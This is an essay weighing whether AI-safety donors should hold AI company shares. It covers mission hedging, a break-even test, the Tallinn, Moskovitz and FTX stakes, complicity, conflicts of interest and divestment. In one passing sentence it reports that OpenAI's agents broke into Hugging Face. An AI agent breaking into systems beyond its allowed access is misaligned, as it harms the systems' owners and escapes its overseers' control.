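The answer depends partly on how much more useful money becomes when AI advances faster. Dickens mostly assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. He compared research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might be the one that makes AI safe. If transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) is a long way off, somebody else will probably draw that idea in time, so the research a donor funds matters less.

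Dickens also modeled donors whose wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and found no plausible inputs that favored hedging. A third possibility was that safety requires some fixed but unknown amount of research. Faster AI might then make extra money less valuable, because nobody could finish the research in time. In that case, a donor might want assets that do well when AI is slow. Dickens acknowledged that he had "basically made up" these functions, and the choice between them can reverse the conclusion about hedging.

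He then estimated the volatility of AI progress, meaning how much its yearly growth varies. He got 18–20% from the revenues of US industries in general, about 15% from AI test scores, and 4–9% from forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Dickens also needed to know how closely share prices follow AI progress. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of only 0.17 with AI test scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was almost as high, at 0.15. He thought even a carefully chosen set of shares could reach at most about 0.5.

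A simplified calculation shows why these numbers matter. If a dollar's value is proportional to AI progress, hedging is worth roughly as much as an extra yearly return of

correlation × volatility of AI progress × volatility of the shares.

With a correlation of 0.2 and volatility of 15% for AI progress and 25% for the shares, that comes to 0.75 percentage points. Raising the correlation to 0.5 and the volatility of AI progress to 20% gives 2.5 points. Dickens expected AI shares to return 7% a year, and a global mix of shares and bonds to return 12% with enough borrowing to make it about as risky as a single large company's shares.

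The hedge can still be the better choice in his full model because the donor already has half her money in the diversified portfolio, and AI shares add a somewhat different risk. The table shows the correlation required for AI shares to beat the global mix.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

Dickens expected higher returns from a portfolio that favors cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. Mission hedging looked worse than that portfolio even on optimistic assumptions. He estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors shouldn't put their next dollar into mission hedging.

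Borrowing is a weak point in the comparison. By Dickens's own figures, a portfolio of US shares with enough borrowing to reach the volatility he assumed would have lost 96% of its value between 1929 and 1932. He thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge after all, and that almost no donors do borrow. He would presumably tell donors to start borrowing, but a charity's trustees may well refuse.

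Dickens's conclusion could also change if AI progress became much more erratic while there was still time to spend the profits, or if AI shares beat the market. Beating the global mix by one percentage point a year would be enough even with a fairly poor hedge, but AI shares would have to beat his preferred portfolio by 3 to 10 points a year. As Dickens pointed out, though, a donor who buys AI shares because they expect higher returns is making an ordinary investment. He left out any effect of investing on AI itself, which would strengthen the case against hedging.

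In 2022 few listed companies worked only on AI, and Anthropic's shares should follow AI progress more closely than Google's did then. But Anthropic's share price also moves for reasons other than AI progress. For example, it fell 27% in the few days between the first trade and 24 November, to $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

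### A break-even test

A simple test can compare the good that donated profits do with the harm from the investment. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured most of the inputs. For each dollar invested:

- r is the extra profit that the investor donates to safety work, beyond what she would have donated from another investment;
- v is the good that each donated dollar does;
- h is the harm from each dollar of new money that the company receives;
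- d is the replacement share.

Investing does more good than harm if

r × v > (1 − d) × h.

Suppose other investors would have supplied 90% of the money without her, so d is 0.9, and the investor donates $10 of extra profit for each dollar she put in. Each dollar invested then adds 10 cents to the company's funding and $10 to safety work's. Investing does no net harm if a dollar donated to safety work offsets at least 1% of the harm from a dollar added to the company's funding. The table gives this minimum for other values.

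| Replacement share (d) | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

An investor who makes a modest profit and is hard to replace needs her donations to be extremely effective. If r is 0.1 and d is 0, each donated dollar would have to undo the harm from ten dollars of new AI investment. If her AI shares do worse than the alternative, r is negative and she has less to donate to safety work.

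Mission hedging matters because r and v can be high together. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. In the fast case, r is 3 and v is 2 units of good per donated dollar. In the slow case, r is −1 and v is 1. Multiplying the average r of 1 by the average v of 1.5 gives 1.5 units of good per dollar invested, but the actual average is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5.

People disagree most about how v compares with h. One argument for a high v is that far less is spent on safety work than on AI development. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on safety. Anthropic was spending roughly $18 billion a year on compute in early 2026, so an extra dollar would increase safety work by 18 times the percentage that it would increase Anthropic's compute. If 1% more safety work offsets the danger from 1% more compute at Anthropic, v is 18 times h. An investor would then need to donate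 only about 6 cents of extra profit per dollar invested to offset the harm, even if nobody else would have invested in their place.

Someone who doubts that researchers can make advanced AI safe, however much funding they get, would put v close to zero, and no realistic profit would then offset the harm. The harm could also be much larger than the investor's proportional share of the compute would suggest. If the investment helps to start a new frontier developer, rivals may react, and h would have to include the effects of that reaction.

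### What Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX did

Semafor reported in 2023 that Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups. His Anthropic stake is probably by far the most valuable of these investments. He told Äripäev that later funding rounds had considerably diluted his investment firm's stake. But according to NDTV Profit, reports cited by CNBC suggest that he could still make tens of billions of dollars.

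If he made $10 billion on the roughly $60 million that Forbes thinks he invested, and donated all of it to safety work, r would be about 167. With a replacement share of 0.5, a donated dollar would then need to offset only 0.3% of the harm from a new dollar. This strongly supports his policy, but only in hindsight. He invested for influence and reportedly expected no profit, so he can't have been counting on such a return in 2021.

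Tallinn's donations so far are much smaller. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn replied that those figures leave out about half of his giving and depend partly on cryptocurrency prices. He has a record of giving money away, but it doesn't yet show what he will do with his Anthropic profits.

According to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free…*, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given away more than $4 billion by the time Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, including grants for global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Moskovitz originally made his fortune at Facebook, so the total is weak evidence of how much his Anthropic stake has added to their giving.

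NDTV Profit reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. If so, the profits seem more likely to reach charities than if he had bought the shares for himself. But Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with affiliated non-profits, so investing through it doesn't by itself mean the money has to go to charity.

The investment in Anthropic by Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, is the clearest case of one that made money without funding safety work. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruist causes. FTX invested $500 million when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). That would have bought roughly 13–15% of the company. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and by early 2024 later funding rounds had reduced its stake to about 7.8%, according to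 the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the shares in two stages:

- They sold most of the stake for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* names the largest buyer as a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, which paid nearly $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street paid nearly $100 million.
- They sold the remaining 15 million shares at about $30 each, for $452 million. The largest buyer was the venture fund manager G Squared, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

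The proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, as Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* explains. Anthropic received nothing from these sales, but it had already received the original $500 million.

FTX made a profit of about $836 million, or $1.67 for each dollar invested. If all of this had gone to safety work and the replacement share had been 0.5, each donated dollar would have needed to offset 30% of the harm from a new dollar of investment. In fact the money went to repaying customers, which was the right use of it, so r was zero. FTX's investment therefore fails the test unless other investors would have supplied all of the money or the investment did no harm.

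The shares also passed to investors with no known interest in AI safety. FTX's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights, so Anthropic didn't lose a friendly voter, but a buyer doesn't take on the previous owner's good intentions when somebody else has to sell the shares.

### Getting the money out in time

A donor can't easily spend shares in a private company, because she needs to find a buyer and the company may have to approve the sale. Tallinn called this illiquidity a big constraint on his giving, and conceded that his policy works poorly if advanced AI arrives very soon. This is a problem for mission hedging because safety money is supposed to be most valuable in the fastest scenarios, which leave the least time to sell shares, choose grants and hire researchers.

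A stock market listing helps, though not immediately. Early shareholders and employees usually have to agree not to sell for some months afterwards, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, which leaves them exposed to any fall in the price until then.

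Owners also have to keep their promises to donate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the company's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. The 80% they have promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs an organization that matches donors with scientific projects, added that spending charitable money well is hard. If a donor expects to give away $10 but only half of it reaches useful projects, her r is 5.

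### When donors own the same shares

If many AI safety donors own AI shares, they will all lose money at the same time when those shares crash. Mission hedging is partly meant to work this way, since donors can better afford to lose money if AI has slowed down. But AI shares could halve while AI kept improving, for example if revenue grew quickly but more slowly than investors had hoped. Donors would then have less money even though the danger hadn't decreased.

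The hypothetical foundation in Roth Tran's model spends all its money at once, so it doesn't have to plan for next year's salaries as a real research group does. If a group's three main donors all own Anthropic shares and the price halves, the group may have to dismiss researchers who will be working elsewhere by the time the price recovers. Similarly, charities lost grants they had been relying on when FTX failed during the 2022 crypto crash.

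Shared wealth also causes a problem when AI does well. If every donor becomes rich at the same time, the best projects will find funding easily and an extra dollar will do less good. Suppose again that the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety. If the co-founders gave just 1% of their promised $112 billion to safety work in one year, they would more than double that. Someone who had bought Anthropic shares to fund safety work in case AI advanced quickly would find that others had already given a lot.

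Dickens argued that donors should consider the combined wealth of everyone with similar aims before choosing their own investments. In 2022 he assumed that almost none of this wealth was in an AI hedge, and estimated that donors should ideally put 5% to 24% of it in one if they could rearrange it all at once. If the co-founders count as donors with similar aims, their pledge alone has probably taken the total above that range. That would be a reason for other donors to hold fewer AI shares, and for early investors to sell some of theirs once they are allowed to.

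### Gaining from AI without funding developers

A donor may be able to hedge without giving money to a frontier developer. Roth Tran suggested that, instead of tobacco shares, an anti-smoking foundation could buy shares in a maker of medical devices for smokers' illnesses, or a mix of other shares that tends to rise and fall with tobacco shares. She expected these to be weaker hedges. For AI, the equivalent might be shares in companies that would profit from using it, such as an insurer that could automate its paperwork. But competition might force these companies to pass the savings on to customers instead of shareholders.

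Dickens considered an "AI progress swap", a contract with a bank that would pay out when AI advanced faster than expected. It could follow AI progress much more closely than any share does, and it wouldn't send money to an AI company. But he thought the bank would probably charge so much that the swap would have a negative expected return, and that a better correlation couldn't make up for even a modestly negative return. The two sides would also have to agree on how to measure AI progress.

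Options are easier to buy. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains a lot of value if the share price soars and can expire worthless if it doesn't. The owner's money goes to whoever sold the option, not to the company. But the seller often buys some of the shares to protect against losses, so the trade can still push up the share price a little.

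Other proposals would make AI development more expensive. An investor could buy and store metals that data centers need, such as copper or gallium, or buy farmland that a developer might otherwise turn into a data center. These might become more valuable if AI grew quickly, and keeping them off the market would slightly raise developers' costs. The effect could fade as higher prices encouraged more mining. Buying shares in a mining company would be a poor substitute, because it could help the company produce more metal and lower those costs.

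## Endorsement, complicity and conflicts of interest

Wei Dai turned down a place in Anthropic's first funding round, mainly for reasons that would apply even if another investor had taken it. In online comments in 2025, he said he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was good for safety, or that he thought Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. He also didn't want to take part in something he thought made human extinction more likely, or to become biased in Anthropic's favor.

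The refusal cost him a great deal of money. As he remembers it, the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and the company was worth more than a thousand times that at its IPO price. Later rounds would have diluted his stake, but it would probably still be worth hundreds of times what he would have paid.

### What an investment signals

Dai believed that Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He considered a kinder explanation, that the company wanted such people to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, the money would have gone through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money and acts as a single shareholder. Its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes, leaving Dai and the other investors with no say. Dai accepted that start-ups often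 do this, but pointed out that such a vehicle can also let each investor direct their own votes.

Someone replied that he could have invested and stated publicly that it wasn't an endorsement, and warned against a "purity spiral". Another participant doubted that this works, because founders tend to shut outspoken critics out of later funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn's experience is mild evidence against that claim, since he publicly called his own investment in Anthropic "proliferation" in 2023 while he still held the shares. But by then the company had been hiring for two years, and his name may already have reassured some of its first recruits.

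Remmelt Ellen proposed that Tallinn publish his specific concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there could make up their own minds and outsiders could hold the executives to account. Tallinn agreed that signaling approval was a real problem. He said it had given him pause at the time and that he had discussed it on a call with "nate & eliezer", almost certainly Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

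He didn't say whether he would adopt the proposal, but replied that he couldn't remember ever worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good. If that is right, he would only need to write such a list for AI companies, which would take little work. The more likely obstacle is that founders would prefer an investor who keeps quiet.

### Judging the rule instead of the act

Tallinn's claim that others would have funded Anthropic is about his own decision. In the earlier example, each of the three investors could say she had added only $4 million, yet together they added $84 million. A critic can therefore ask what happens if everyone in a similar position follows the rule "invest, because others would".

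Tallinn accepted that this criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. Under the more common causal decision theory, a person should choose the act with the best effects. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose two copies of a program play a game once. Each scores more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both score more if neither betrays than if both do. A program that follows causal decision theory betrays its copy, while one that follows functional decision theory cooperates because it takes into account that its copy will make the same choice.

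Now suppose there is a probability p that the other two investors would refuse if the first one did, purely because they reason as she does. Her refusal then costs the company, on average,

(1 − p) × $4 million + p × $84 million.

That is $4 million if p is zero, $8 million if p is 5%, and $44 million if p is 50%. The policy argument therefore requires some link between people's decisions, but people don't have to think identically.

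Dai doubts that his choices are closely linked to those of many other people. Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal as an example of this kind of reasoning, and Dai corrected him. Dai had proposed a forerunner of functional decision theory, but he said he was very confused about how to apply such theories and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guessed that the people whose choices are truly linked to his own are little more than copies of himself in other possible universes. Real people differ in how much risk they tolerate, how readily they give money away and what they believe about AI, so two of them can make the same decision for quite different reasons.

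Tallinn explained that he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts, and he still thought he and Dai belonged in the same group. He had also noted that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow roughly the same policy as he does. This is some evidence of a link, but the similarity could have a more ordinary cause, such as shared advisers. Ellen writes that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Tallinn and Dai are evidence for Dai's view, because they had similar worries about the same company but made opposite choices.

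Another participant thought that functional decision theory could only link the decisions of people who believe in it. If an investor refuses to invest *because of* the theory, investors who have never heard of it will keep investing.

None of this defeats the policy argument. Many people vote without any theory of how their decision is linked to other people's, because they don't want to exempt themselves from a rule they expect others to follow. But the argument doesn't necessarily favor refusing to invest. Tallinn's rule is to both invest and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and if everyone like him followed it, their donations would add up along with their investments.

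### Profiting from a wrong

The complicity argument against owning AI shares is that if building a dangerous technology is wrong, so is profiting from it, even if it would have been built without the investor's money. Similarly, someone who takes some of the money from a robbery does wrong even if the robbery would have happened without him. One participant in an online discussion about AI safety donors compared those donors to climate donors who invest in oil companies.

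The usual reply is that refusing leaves the profit to someone less scrupulous. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, opposes chemical weapons, but an older colleague can get him a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought that someone who judges acts only by their consequences would have to tell George to accept. He objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more consideration to weigh, and ignores that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does.

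An Anthropic employee who has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, and expects to donate most of the rest, has given the investor's version of the reply. They don't think the shares affect their decisions much, and they think the good the money can do outweighs any effect there is. The reply is much weaker for someone who keeps the profit, because the money then goes to one private owner instead of another. It is also stronger for existing shares, which someone will own anyway, than for investment in a start-up that might never open without it.

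Dai saw a wider problem with his refusal. If other people gain wealth and influence by doing things he considers unethical, he falls behind unless he gives up his ethics and copies them.

The complicity argument depends largely on whether building frontier AI is wrong. An investor who thinks a careful developer makes the world safer is not, on that view, complicit in anything wrong. The argument is stronger against Tallinn, who said in 2023 that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

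Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, explored a future in which companies build AGI and people around the world can buy their shares. He described this as basically the status quo. Dai also found it hard to accept that founders and early investors who had, in his view, increased the risk of extinction would receive enormous returns or extra influence over the future.

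The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that these people had acted under the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. He thought moral praise and condemnation were better tools, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*. Higher taxes would also fit his model if they stayed well below 100%. He gave the example of an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion, a threshold that no early investor in Anthropic is likely to reach. Bostrom was defending letting investors keep their money, and Dai can accept that defense and still blame them for investing.

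### Whether shareholders would resist a pause

A long pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of AI shares, so donors who hold them have a financial incentive to believe a pause is unwise or impossible. One forum participant, who wanted such donors to sell, mocked them by imagining a donor who says "I would be in favour of a Pause, if I thought it was possible" while privately wanting his Anthropic shares to rise tenfold first.

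Somebody suggested holding the shares in a charitable account so that the owner couldn't spend the money on herself. The critic answered that the conflict would remain, because a donor who hopes to give away a billion dollars also wants the shares to rise. This seems right, and generous people may even find the bias harder to notice, since they can tell themselves that a higher share price is good for the world.

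A supporter of holding AI shares pointed out that seven big technology companies already made up around 30% of the S&P 500, and asked whether people should avoid index funds too. The critic, who mostly held cryptocurrency and stakes in start-ups, thought this went too far, because an index fund automatically holds less AI stock if AI companies do badly. The supporter didn't accept that this made the fund neutral, and listed alternatives such as funds that exclude technology companies or hold every company in equal amounts. A person could also bet against AI companies, but gaining from their failure would be a conflict of interest too.

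Holding an index fund instead of only AI shares reduces a donor's financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a pause halves the price of AI shares and leaves other shares unchanged. A donor with $10 million entirely in AI companies would lose $5 million. If she held the same amount in an index fund with 30% in AI companies, she would lose $1.5 million.

Avoiding the conflict could be expensive. Another participant imagined AI companies growing from 5% of the index to 50% as AI transformed the economy. An index investor would then have about a tenth as much as someone who had held only AI shares, and an investor who had held none would have about a twentieth as much. The participant still felt uneasy about holding AI shares, and also worried that a crash would make AI safety advocates look like alarmists, whatever the advocates owned.

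There is little evidence of how strongly owning shares affects people's views on a pause. Tallinn is a clear exception to the prediction, since he supported the 2023 pause letter while he owned part of Anthropic. But he is unusually rich and had been warning about AI for years, so he may not be typical of shareholders.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, edited a post to state explicitly that she owned significant equity in Anthropic, and added that she also owned shares in OpenAI. He declined to give the amount and said he wasn't denying that the conflict might affect his views. Readers can allow for a bias they know about, but they can't tell how much to correct for it.

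The problem is harder when whole organizations rely on the same wealth. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Even if every investigator is honest, funders could favor groups whose work is less likely to hurt the companies' share prices.

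Many smaller donors are in the same position. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a company program that matches charitable gifts with extra shares, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

### Coxon's "blood money"

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before he could keep any shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

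At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he accepted that giving the shares away would strengthen his moral position, and said he would do it "if I thought for a moment that donating it would change anything". After people ridiculed him on social media, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organizations, without naming any, according to The Standard (2026). He hasn't disclosed how many shares he owns.

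Coxon had earned the shares as pay, so neither keeping nor selling them would change how much money OpenAI had. Reich's question was about credibility, and the evidence on that is mixed. The shares hadn't stopped Coxon from accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, but they gave his critics an easy way to dismiss him. His doubt that a donation would change anything is odd, since safety organizations could use the money even if OpenAI never noticed. The pledge addresses his personal profit but only part of the conflict of interest, because until he sells the shares, the organizations he means to support will gain if OpenAI's value rises.

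### Divestment as political protest

Coxon now thinks that only political action will slow AI companies down. Participants in a 2026 forum debate disagreed about whether divestment could help bring about such action. The person who started the debate argued that governments find it easier to regulate an unprofitable, unpopular industry, as with fossil fuels. They argued that one investor's sale does little, but many public sales could change opinion. They also thought that well-known critics of AI undermine their warnings when they promote it, and compared a contest for AI-written fiction to a climate activist's contest for the best steak cooked over coal.

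Several people disagreed:

- One thought the effect was far too small to matter during an investment frenzy, and preferred that safety groups spend their effort elsewhere.
- Another argued that investors had abandoned fossil fuels only once solar power and batteries were cheap enough to replace them, whereas nothing comparable can replace AI.
- A third said that industries become too expensive to finance because of legal risks and restrictions, not because investors spontaneously ignore a profit.

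The person who started the debate replied that divestment and lobbying can support each other, and that most companies using AI were so far doing only slightly better than others. They later conceded that selling listed shares is mainly a signal, and is most useful when done by large endowments and funds that supply capital.

Past divestment campaigns give this narrower claim some support. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that the campaign to divest from apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on share prices. Yet the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, after years of campus protests over universities' investments. In 2013, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed divestment campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid, and found that nearly all had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws. The same public anger may have produced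 both the campaigns and the laws, so divestment may deserve only part of the credit.

Those campaigns also had a simple demand that a university or pension fund could announce. An investor concerned about AI alignment who quietly sells $5,000 of Alphabet shares sends no signal. If a large university sold its AI shares and called for a pause, newspapers would report it, and the university would have to explain why its researchers and students still used the companies' products.
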